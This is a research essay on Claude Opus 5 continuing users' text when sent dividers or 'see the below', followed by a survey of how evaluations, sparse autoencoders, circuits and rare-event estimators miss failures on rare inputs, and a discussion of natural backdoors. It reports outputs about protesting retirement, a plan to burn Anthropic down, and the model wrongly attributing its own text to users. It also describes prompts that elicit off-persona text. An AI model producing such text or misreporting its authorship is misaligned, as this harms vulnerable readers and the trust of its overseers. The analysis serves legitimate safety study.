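Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Three days later, people on X were reporting that the model sometimes continued a user's message instead of answering it. A message containing only three hyphens could produce a short story, a technical specification or an interview with an invented person. Other replies began mid-sentence, even though the user had not written the start of the sentence.

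### The first days

Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student who studies AI-related delusions, traced the order of events in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026). The first posts on X appeared on 27 July. The next day, Austin’s Nerdy Things, a personal blog, published measurements in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. On 29 July, Matt Henderson shared another version on X that used the words "see the below" followed by a dash. It spread to Reddit and to the forum LessWrong, where users compared their attempts under the post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026).

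It isn't always clear what people typed, because some websites turn two or three hyphens into one long dash. The first edition of Nicholls's essay lists "--" among the inputs that don't work, but the LessWrong copy has a long dash in the same place. Under *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a user failed to reproduce the effect and someone suggested swapping one kind of dash for another, but the page shows both as the same character. The user then reported continuations about 70 percent of the time.

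Other people had more trouble producing the effect. One tried more than 30 times on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and succeeded only through the API, the interface that programs use to reach the model. Another compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some couldn't produce the effect at all, probably because Anthropic handled their requests differently.

Nicholls found the failure mainly in Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A LessWrong commenter also reported it in Fable, another Anthropic model. So did some of the X users quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), one of whom called Fable's continuations "relatively normal" compared with Opus 5's.

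From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the failure in Opus 5, though it was still easier to trigger in Opus 4.8. One LessWrong commenter thought Anthropic had patched claude.ai. The change looks like a fix, but differences between accounts could give the same impression. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote the essay.

### What sets it off

The blogger made 649 calls to Opus 5 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and 720 through Anthropic's own API. One early test on Bedrock compared short messages, with no other instructions to the model:

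| Message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| "---" | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| "===" | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| HTML code for a horizontal rule, "...", "1.", ">" and similar | 84–223 |
| "--" | 96 |
| "-" | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The blogger counted the first six as triggers. To "--" and "-", Opus 5 sensibly replied that the message looked empty.

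Most of the triggers belong to Markdown, a notation for formatting text. Two number signs begin a heading, and three hyphens on their own line draw a horizontal rule. The HTML code for the same rule didn't cause the effect, so the blogger concluded that the trigger was Markdown grammar.

That rule doesn't quite fit the results. Under the usual Markdown standard, ">" is a valid (empty) quotation and both "1." and "-" are valid list items, yet none of them worked. "===" did, although it is plain text when it stands alone. A more accurate rule may be that the triggers are marks people use to divide a document or start a new part of it.

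The test can't settle such details, because it used only 72 calls for all these messages, or about five each, and reply lengths varied widely. Replies to ten identical calls with "---" ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens, so a single long reply among five could raise an average by almost 1,000. The difference between "##" and "--" is probably real, but the order of the triggers may be due to chance.

Many of the documents were about maps. The stem "cartograph" appeared in the first line of 14 of 160 early replies, and Nicholls independently got a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". When the blogger sent the unfinished title "# The Cartographer of", the model completed it with a word for something absent or unfinished in 10 of 12 runs. It never did so in 24 runs of "# The Cobbler of", which it usually completed with a place name. The blogger thinks titles about people who represent things,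 such as cartographers and archivists, lead to words for absence, while titles about people who make things lead to villages. But the post includes no stories requested in the normal way, so Opus 5 may often write about cartographers in those too.

The blog post is an informal study with small samples and no peer review. The blogger did nearly everything in one sitting. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, which can't have changed the replies but may have affected how they were sorted and interpreted. The blogger also added runs to some of the unfinished-title tests after seeing unclear results, which makes the statistics for those tests less reliable. But the blogger listed the failed hypotheses, had an OpenAI model review the work, and withdrew two findings as a result of that review. The post also links to the scripts and raw replies.

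### Finishing the user's word

Some replies started with fragments such as "'d like you to write". Text from the template around each message could have been leaking into the answer, or the model could have been continuing what the user had typed.

To find out, the blogger sent the opening of a typical blog file, which starts with three hyphens and a list of settings, and stopped after the line "layout: post". The replies began with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:", which turn the last word into "post_id:", "post_title:" and "post_categories:", all plausible names for further settings. A template is written in advance, so it can't contain the right ending for whatever word a user happens to type. The test therefore rules out leaked template text as the source of these fragments.

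Another possible fault in the template is a missing marker at the end of the user's turn, which would also make the model continue the user's text. However, a missing marker should affect any unfinished message. The blogger sent "The quick brown fo" twelve times, and each time Opus 5 replied that the message seemed to be cut off. But when a title broke off in the middle of a word inside a blog file's settings, the model continued the file. The effect also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, so it probably came from how the model read the text rather than from a broken template.

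### One line in the system prompt

The operator of a chatbot can place instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The early tests had no system prompt. The blogger then tested different conditions on Anthropic's API and counted how often "---" produced a document. In some conditions, the model could write out its reasoning before answering, a feature Anthropic calls thinking.

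| Condition | Replies with a document |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, thinking on | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking on | 1 of 12 |
| A sentence saying that Claude is chatting with a user through a messaging interface | 0 of 24 |

With so few runs, the true rates could differ a good deal from these counts; even 0 of 24 is compatible with a rate of up to about 12 percent. But the difference between the longer system prompt and the short one is far too large to be chance. Mentioning a user and a conversation in the instructions seems to help, because an empty message then makes sense as the user's mistake. Thinking didn't help by itself, but it did help when combined with the short prompt.

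Several people got continuations on claude.ai, which has a system prompt, by sending "see the below" and similar messages. The blogger therefore went too far in concluding that the failure mainly affected programs using the API without a proper system prompt and that ordinary chatbots were fine. The count of 0 of 24 applies only to a bare "---". A message that announces more text is much stronger evidence that more text will follow, so the same system prompt might not prevent the failure.

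Tang and colleagues cite user reports as evidence of glitch tokens in Opus 5. If those reports are about unfinished prompts, the label is misleading. Three hyphens are very common in documents, and "see the below" consists of everyday words. Opus 5 also read the hyphens correctly, since it continued the blog file with suitable settings. GlitchPatch would therefore leave such a prompt unchanged. These inputs are unusual because the message ends where a document would continue.

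### Why the model continues the text

Users mostly explained the behavior as a return to "base model mode". *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that techniques from before ChatGPT for prompting base models were effective again. For example, writing "see the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one. Base models continue any text, whoever wrote it, which would explain why replies started mid-sentence, switched between speakers and varied so much in length and genre.

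But the wording doesn't fit a base model so well. Nicholls and the LessWrong post both noticed that when Opus 5 invented messages from users, it gave them Claude's verbal habits, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing". A model trained only on a broad range of human writing should produce more varied voices. A LessWrong commenter disagreed and found the text much more human than Claude's normal style, but nobody has compared a random sample of the outputs with human writing or with Claude's normal style. The base model of Opus 5 isn't public, so outsiders can't test it with the same prompts. Most likely, the assistant was continuing text with its later training still in effect.

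That doesn't explain why the model started continuing the text. Before the blogger's study, someone on X had suggested that the model treated the user's turn as unfinished, and a LessWrong commenter likewise called it a problem of "role perception". On this view, a model identifies the speaker partly from the template's markers and partly from the content. People who write "see the below" and add a divider usually paste something underneath. If the content suggests strongly enough that the user's text isn't over, the model writes the rest.

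The test with the blog file and the effect of mentioning a user in the system prompt both support this explanation. Opus 5 also made the opposite mistake. In one run it invented a user's message about making mooncakes for a grandmother, broke off, and opened a tag that normally introduces its private reasoning. It then reasoned about the message as if a real user had sent it, and gave advice on the dough. Such confusion was rare, since stray tags appeared in only about 1 percent of the replies the blogger received.

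When users asked Opus 5 why it had written such a reply, its answers firmly attributed the text to them. These answers are weak evidence about the cause, because a model has no reliable way to look up why it produced an earlier reply. But the conversation record labels the text as the model's own, so the answers are at least another mistake about who wrote what.

The two explanations complement each other. Confusion about who is speaking can explain when the model starts continuing the prompt, and ordinary next-token prediction can explain what it then writes.

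### The themes of the outputs

Many outputs dealt with mental illness, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and the model's own suffering. A LessWrong commenter suggested that these outputs drew mainly on safety training, in which the model presumably sees many conversations with distressed or manipulative users. The commenter's examples included an invented user who had stopped taking lithium and believed they had solved AI alignment, and a long exchange about childhood abuse.

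This is plausible, but the evidence for it is selective. The post's author thought people were sharing these outputs more often than, for example, cooking recipes, but agreed that they seemed more common than usual. The commenter had mostly used "see the transcript below", which invites a conversation. The blogger used "---" and "##" and got cartographers, a log from a deep-sea research station and an essay on the word "brake". Nicholls's outputs were full of "AI psychosis", but Nicholls had claude.ai's memory feature switched on, and it had stored notes about research on that subject.

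The prompts that attracted the most attention shaped the answer even more. One asked Claude to put something in its own words and ended with a divider and "Dario and Amanda," the beginning of a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Amanda Askell, who also works there. Many of the completions were pleas or complaints from Claude, which some readers took as a glimpse of its real feelings. Mowshowitz warned that such a prompt pulls the model in a particular direction, though he also thought the results deserved an investigation.

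His post quotes janus, one of the researchers who had used glitch tokens to identify GPT-3 models in 2023. janus argued that other Claude models don't produce the same mix of themes when they continue text. janus also suggested, labeling it speculation, that training against jailbreaks may include prompts that push the model to claim consciousness or protest against being retired. Such training would teach the model to reject those claims, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that. Mowshowitz also considered it plausible that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 largely on the outputs of another of its models, Mythos 5, with too much emphasis on capability.

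Nobody has published counts that would test these ideas. One of Mowshowitz's readers sensibly proposed asking the model the same questions in three frames (one neutral, one that rewards humility and one that rewards distress), repeating each several times in fresh sessions, and having people score the answers without knowing which frame produced them. If the model's claims about itself change with the frame, they are weak evidence about the model. Nicholls's examples already suggest that they are weak evidence, since the same unfinished sentence, "The truth is", led in one run to a declaration that Claude was conscious and in another to a poem about having no inner life.

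### Were these other people's messages?

Many users suspected that Opus 5 was revealing private data, because some outputs looked exactly like requests from strangers or letters from Anthropic employees. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Armbruster considered whether the model had leaked employees' chat logs from 2024 and 2025 and decided it was "almost certainly" making them up.

Nicholls gives better reasons for the same conclusion. The supposed users wrote like Claude more consistently than real users in a leaked log would. Many outputs contained details of Nicholls's own life, which can't have come from another person's conversation. One message was written in Nicholls's name and used mostly accurate family details, but the anecdote was false and the grammar wasn't Nicholls's. The memory feature had presumably given the model a summary of the facts without samples of Nicholls's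 writing. A model trained on huge numbers of user messages can invent a new one without copying any of them.

Nicholls couldn't disprove a leak, and a model can repeat training text word for word. But a convincing case for a leak would need an output that matches a real person's message, and none of these accounts contains such an output.

### Whether safety training held

The blogger argued that the failure wasn't a jailbreak. In one run without a system prompt, the model wrote a long dialogue called "The Uncensored Model", on the idea that removing a model's constraints doesn't set it free. When the blogger added an instruction saying the model was Sydney and had a hidden "shadow self", the model denied that any such self existed.

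Nicholls disagreed. The several hundred outputs included a detailed scene of a suicide attempt and a passage in which Claude called Anthropic a fraud and planned to burn it to the ground. A normal conversation about Nicholls's work would hardly have produced such text, which could harm a vulnerable reader. Nicholls didn't see this as the real Claude, since the next output usually presented a completely different character.

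The blogger and Nicholls were partly talking about different things. The blogger meant that the model kept its values when challenged, and Nicholls's outputs largely support this. Opus 5 often invented users who demanded something dangerous, such as a recipe for poison, but whenever it then spoke as Claude, it refused. Many of the worst passages also ended with a change of speaker, for example to a user who asked for comments on a piece of fiction. Nicholls was concerned with what the model wrote before and around such moments, when it wasn't speaking as Claude. Assistant training normally keeps that material out of a conversation, but it didn't in these outputs.

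Both sides have thin evidence. The blogger relied on two replies. Nicholls chose the examples by hand and often added an opening reasoning tag and a leading phrase such as "Anthropic is a", which makes a hostile completion more likely. A LessWrong commenter wrote that the trick could get the model to break its rules but gave no example.

The API's safety system, which can stop a reply and withhold the text, did so in 10.7 percent of the blogger's 720 direct calls, almost all of them with unfinished documents. The unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a stop in 12 of 12 runs. Removing the number or replacing "Cartographer" with "Blacksmith" led to no stops in 12 runs each, and replacing "Maintenance Log" with "Survey Log" led to one. The blogger had no explanation for this, and the title contains nothing dangerous. The stops show that some safety measures were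 active, but we can learn little from them about whether those measures react to the right things.

In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's system prompt than on the API without one. The card concerns normal requests, and Mowshowitz complained that its evaluations had missed the unfinished-prompt behavior. A direct test of whether this behavior affects refusals would add a standard set of harmful requests to prompts that reliably cause continuation, then compare the refusal rate with the rate for the same requests in normal messages. Neither the blogger nor Nicholls ran this test.

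## Why tests on ordinary text miss rare inputs

The evaluations in Opus 5's system card used normal requests, so they had little chance of catching a failure triggered by a bare row of hyphens. Most tests of language models have the same weakness because they report an average over a sample of text or prompts, and a very rare input either doesn't appear in the sample or barely changes the average.

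### How little a rare failure changes the numbers

Researchers often judge a model by its average loss per token, which they measure in *nats* when they use natural logarithms. Imagine a token that occurs once in a billion tokens of text and adds 10 nats of loss to each of the next 100 tokens. That is a severe failure, since 10 extra nats make the right token about 22,000 times less probable. Spread over a billion tokens, however, it raises the average loss by only

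10 · 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001 nats per token

A test text of 10 million tokens has about a 1 percent chance of containing this token. If it does, the failure raises the average loss by 0.0001 nats. If the loss on a single token typically differs from the average by 3 nats, chance alone shifts the average for the whole text by about 0.001 nats, ten times as much. A description of the model that leaves out the failure can therefore fit ordinary text almost perfectly.

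Counting failures has a similar limit. If a model fails on a share p of all prompts, the probability that n random prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 / n. After a million prompts without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion prompts. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion prompts without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample without failures can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

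The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. Testing a model on a million typical chat messages gives little information about how it behaves when someone pastes in a game log or deliberately looks for failures.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to describe what happens inside a model, but they usually build and check their descriptions on sampled text, so they can miss rare inputs too.

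A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + a_1 · d_1 + a_2 · d_2 + …

Here x is the vector, b is a constant, and each d is a direction that researchers call a *feature*. Each a is the strength of one feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as French text or a closing bracket. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an autoencoder for GPT-4o's base model. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active for each token. Its developers used 136 billion tokens of text like the model's training data to train it to reconstruct the model's vectors as accurately as possible.

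A common score is the share of variation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over a sample of tokens, x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average vector. A perfect autoencoder scores 0, and one that always returns the average vector scores 1. Suppose an autoencoder did no better than returning the average vector on the 100 tokens after the once-in-a-billion token. If those tokens' vectors had a normal length, its score would worsen by at most about one ten-millionth.

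Training also does little to preserve an autoencoder feature for such a token. In the GPT-4o autoencoder, a feature counted as dead if it hadn't been active for 10 million tokens, and an extra term in the training objective pushed dead features toward other uses. A feature that responded only to a token that appears once in a billion tokens would have been active about 136 times in the whole run, so it would have counted as dead nearly all the time.

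*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that autoencoders reconstruct rarer token sequences less accurately. It also argues that the most common tokens get their own features, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. If a glitch token shares a feature with a normal word, a researcher who looks only at the features will see the normal word. A shared feature for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" might even be informative, but a researcher couldn't detect it from the average score.

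Standard sparse autoencoders also work badly on inputs that produce unusually large vectors. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard autoencoder uses about 63 of its 64 active features on one dominant direction for such a token, which leaves almost none for the rest of the token's content. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) sorted tokens by the length of their vectors. On the longest quarter, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals, although it did as well as a newer design on the other three quarters. That quarter is too large a share of tokens to count as rare, but a long run of "poem" also produces very large vectors in Llama 2, so an autoencoder may work badly on the same inputs that make the model drift.

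### Simplified causal models

A *simplified causal model* describes which parts of a network produce an answer, and how. A common kind is a *circuit*, a small subset of the network's components that is supposed to do a particular task. To test a circuit, researchers run the network on one sentence but replace the output of every component outside the circuit with that component's output on a different sentence. If the circuit really does the task, the network's predictions should hardly change. Researchers usually report how well the predictions with and without the replacements agree, averaged over many sentences.

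uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases instead. They tested three published circuits in small models. One completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a necklace to" with the right name. Another finds the next parameter in the description of a Python function, and the third picks a year later than a given one. For each circuit they combined 1,000 test sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences, and measured the disagreement by the KL divergence:

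D = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, p_i is the full model's probability for token i, and q_i is the circuit's. If the two probabilities are equal for every token, D is 0.

| Circuit | Average D | Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 pairs | Largest D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the names circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Neither word was rare in the test, which used only eight different objects, so an average can also hide failures on quite common inputs. The years circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases.

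They also calculated that only about 1,050 samples are needed to set a limit on such disagreements that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of inputs stay below. But the disagreements can be any size on the remaining 1 percent, which includes every input in this report.

A simplified version of a model can also do either worse or better than the original on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the attention step. When they kept only the four directions in which its vectors varied most, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Another simplification, which made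 each position attend to a single earlier one, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. This second kind of error is worse for safety, because anyone relying on the simplified model would expect the original to succeed on inputs where the original fails.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how simplifying a network's representations can hide a feature. In one small network, the two strongest directions were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A direction that matters only for a few inputs contributes little variation to a sample, so keeping only the strongest directions will tend to drop it.

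A limited literature search found no study that tests sparse autoencoders or circuits on glitch tokens. The experiment would be easy in GPT-2. A researcher could compare an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on confirmed glitch tokens with its errors on normal tokens, then feed the reconstructions back into the model. If the model then gave a different wrong answer, or repeated the token correctly, the autoencoder would have lost whatever caused the failure.

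### Searching instead of sampling

A search doesn't depend on how often an input occurs. Llama 3 has 128,256 vocabulary entries, and a system that runs 1,000 short prompts per second can test all of them once in about two minutes. Combinations are much harder:

| Input | Number of possibilities | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,256 | 2 minutes |
| Two tokens | 16 billion | 190 days |
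| Three tokens | 2 × 10^15 | 67,000 years |

A large company could test every pair of tokens, but nobody can test every triple. Even the first row covers only one prompt per token, and the rest of the prompt also affects how the model responds. Watkins found the outburst for " petertodd" only because he had added the word "immediately" to the prompt.

Knowing something about the cause makes a search much smaller. Jang and colleagues had to consider only about 71,000 pairs in Llama 3.1, because they were looking for incomplete characters that fit together. A search for drift like that of "poem" could repeat each vocabulary entry a few thousand times, which would take 128,256 long prompts. But researchers only knew to try these kinds of input after someone had noticed a failure or worked out a mechanism.

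When the cause of strange behavior leaves signs in the weights, inspecting them can narrow the search further. Embedding detectors find under-trained tokens this way, without needing any text that contains them. The exact test by Grivas and colleagues covers every possible final state, so it can prove that a token never scores highest. But these signs rarely show what the model will do. A short embedding, for example, doesn't indicate whether the model will answer with an insult or with "distribute". And nobody has reported any signs in the weights for the unfinished prompts that make Opus 5 behave strangely.

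### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tested how well one can estimate the probability of an event that a sample would almost never contain. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. For each kind, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model ranked first as the next token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

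Two of their methods rely on *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) its probability in the altered sample, each input that causes the event counts as

p(x) / q(x)

Suppose the event happens when, and only when, one token appears, and that token normally appears in one of every million inputs. If the altered sample contains the token half the time, each hit counts as 0.000001 / 0.5, or two millionths. Half the inputs are hits, so the average over all inputs is one millionth, which is the event's true rate.

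To find a good altered sample, the first method uses gradients to estimate which tokens raise the target's score, then makes those tokens more frequent, treating each position separately. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors inputs with a high target score, so it can find pairs of tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods estimate the event's probability without looking for inputs that cause it. The first measures how far the target's score falls below the top score and fits a bell curve to the gaps. The second collects about 65,000 final states, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial states would produce the target. Its estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

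Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

p / q − ln(p / q) − 1

This is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average scores were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
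| Search by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The searches did best, but they still scored about as badly as an estimate that is always ten times too high. That is still useful when the possible answers span four orders of magnitude. The recombined states and the search by position got steadily worse as the models grew from one layer to two to four, which is a bad sign for using them on a model with a hundred layers. The random walk did best on the largest model.

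The experiment covered only single output tokens, at temperature 0, and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. Real failures usually involve longer answers to coherent prompts. The searches also work only if they find at least one input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton describe a case where this fails, a model that computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code of fixed length) from its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate if one treats the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that don't search, although theirs did worse than the searches.

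In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same models and found a flaw in the scoring. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real rare failure. They did this partly because the score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Without the adjustment, the searches often returned zero for the rarest events, and the estimates from recombined states were too high.

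Their own method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many final states, keeps those in which the target scores highest, generates variations that stay above that cutoff, and repeats. If six rounds each keep one state in ten, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the others in two models and roughly tied with recombining states in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining states could do better because it errs on the high side. Both methods may also count final states that no actual prompt produces.

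### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used full-sized assistants and realistic prompts. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt can be dangerous even if the model's first answer to it is harmless. Each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A test that records one answer per prompt shows only whether the behavior occurred in that answer, but these probabilities show how close each prompt came to producing it.

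The researchers converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then took the ten highest scores in a test set and fitted a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.03 percent and the worst in 1,000 has 1.8 percent. Extending the line would give about 14 percent for the worst in 10,000 and about 37 percent for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect a serious failure after release without having seen one in testing.

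For the main test, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than collecting and judging many answers. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes and models, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

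These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the researchers assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts. For glitch tokens, the straight line itself is the main problem. It extends a trend among prompts that differ gradually, and a prompt with a glitch token may behave nothing like the others. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calculates how often such a separate group would go unnoticed. If a share ε of prompts belongs to it, the probability that a test of m prompts contains none of them while N later prompts contain at least one is about

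e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

Suppose a model fails on a rare input that appears in one prompt in 10 million. There is about a 99 percent chance that a test of 100,000 prompts will miss the input and that it will then appear in the next 100 million prompts. Near misses in the test can't be used to predict the failure, because none of them involve the input that causes it.

Two other papers from 2026 estimate how often a model gives rare answers to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, samples from it, and reweights the answers as in importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a similar approach, and notes that even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often if a billion people ran AI agents continuously. Both methods could measure how often " guiActiveUn" leads to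 a particular strange reply, but someone would first have to think of putting it in the prompt.

### Odd prompts on current models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating how strange inputs affect current models. Its program picks 40 random but related points in the embedding space of a freely available model, takes the nearest token to each, and sends the resulting text to the model under test. It then moves toward prompts that cause longer or more repetitive answers, in rounds like those of Parulekar and Liu. The program needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

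With prompts built from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, the model used its entire budget on hidden reasoning and returned no text. The figure for Claude partly reflects Anthropic's safety filter, which blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts. Estimating that figure took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the method's average estimates agreed with the sampled rates, but Eshra and colleagues haven't checked it for much rarer events.

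The figures don't predict how often users will see such answers, because people rarely type 40 nearly random tokens. They also depend heavily on which model the prompts are built from. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability was 0.9 percent with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B and 54.5 percent with prompts built from its own embeddings. Glitch tokens might explain part of this difference. A program that picks the token nearest to a random point may often pick tokens near the center of the embeddings, where GPT-J's odd strings lie. A model is more likely to read such a string as a single token if the string comes from its own vocabulary. But two of the other models showed the opposite pattern, so counting the under-trained tokens in these prompts would be a useful check.

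## What glitch tokens show about behavior nobody planted

A model could behave well in every test and then do something harmful on an input nobody tried. Researchers have deliberately trained models to do this. Glitch tokens are the best-known case of unplanned strange behavior on rare inputs, so they may help us judge whether harmful behavior could also arise without anyone intending it.

### The argument in four steps

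The argument from glitch tokens to this worry goes like this:

1. Ordinary training left some models with behavior that appears only on rare inputs.
2. Nobody intended that behavior.
3. Descriptions of the models that rested on normal text didn't predict it.
4. A description can therefore agree with a model on normal text and still leave out other behavior of this kind, including harmful behavior.

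The evidence for the first step is very good, especially Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test on GPT-J and the token counts from OLMo's training data.

The second step is nearly as secure. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would settle the matter for GPT-3, but models from many companies fail in the same way. In OLMo, most of the failures probably come from an ordinary decision to reuse another model's tokenizer. It's also hard to think why anyone would want a chatbot to say "distribute" when it reads a Reddit username.

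The third step is historically accurate, but the fact that people missed the behavior doesn't prove that their methods couldn't have caught it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and two researchers found the odd strings in its vocabulary almost four years later, while working on something else. Before then, hardly anyone had tried to predict how a model would respond to such strings. Nobody has since checked whether a sparse autoencoder or a circuit built on normal text would have revealed the failures.

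The fourth step combines two claims that need separate treatment. The first is that good agreement on normal text can't rule out unusual behavior on rare inputs. This follows from the arithmetic of sampling and would be true even if nobody had ever found a glitch token, but glitch tokens provide many real examples.

The second claim, that the missing behavior could be harmful, is extrapolation. The argument allows for harmful behavior but doesn't show that it is likely. We can learn very little from a thousand tokens that a model misspells about how often training produces a model that does damage when it reads a certain phrase.

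### Gaps in training and learned triggers

One objection is that glitch tokens and backdoors have little in common except that both involve rare inputs. On this view, a backdoor is behavior the model learned, whereas the model hardly saw the glitch token in training, so it has no rule for it and its output is arbitrary.

This objection is right for most glitch tokens. GlitchPatch fixed most of them by giving the model the same text in different tokens. If the model had learned a rule about what the string means, that rule should usually still have applied when the text was split differently.

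The best reply is that some other unplanted triggers do come from learning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) looked for such triggers mainly in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes. It defined a "natural backdoor" as one fixed change to inputs that makes a normally trained model put most of them into a chosen wrong class, although a person would still see the right one.

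Their simplest example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the model's classification of 90 percent of the test reviews in two collections, one of which contains 25,000. With the word added, the model labeled one review negative even though it calls the film beautiful and gorgeous. The effect may come from mentions of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, but that is only a guess.

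For images, the simplest trigger is a small patch. The altered image x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original image, δ is the patch pattern, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch replaces a pixel and 0 elsewhere. A program searches for the m and δ that minimize

L(f(x′), t) + λ · R

Here L measures how far the model f is from choosing the target class t, R is a penalty that grows steeply as the patch approaches a size limit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In VGG16, a widely used image model, the search found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1 percent of the image. The patch made the model assign 93.8 percent of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class.

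Tao and colleagues scanned 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, including at least one in every model. Each of the 14 language classifiers had a trigger of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80 percent of the time.

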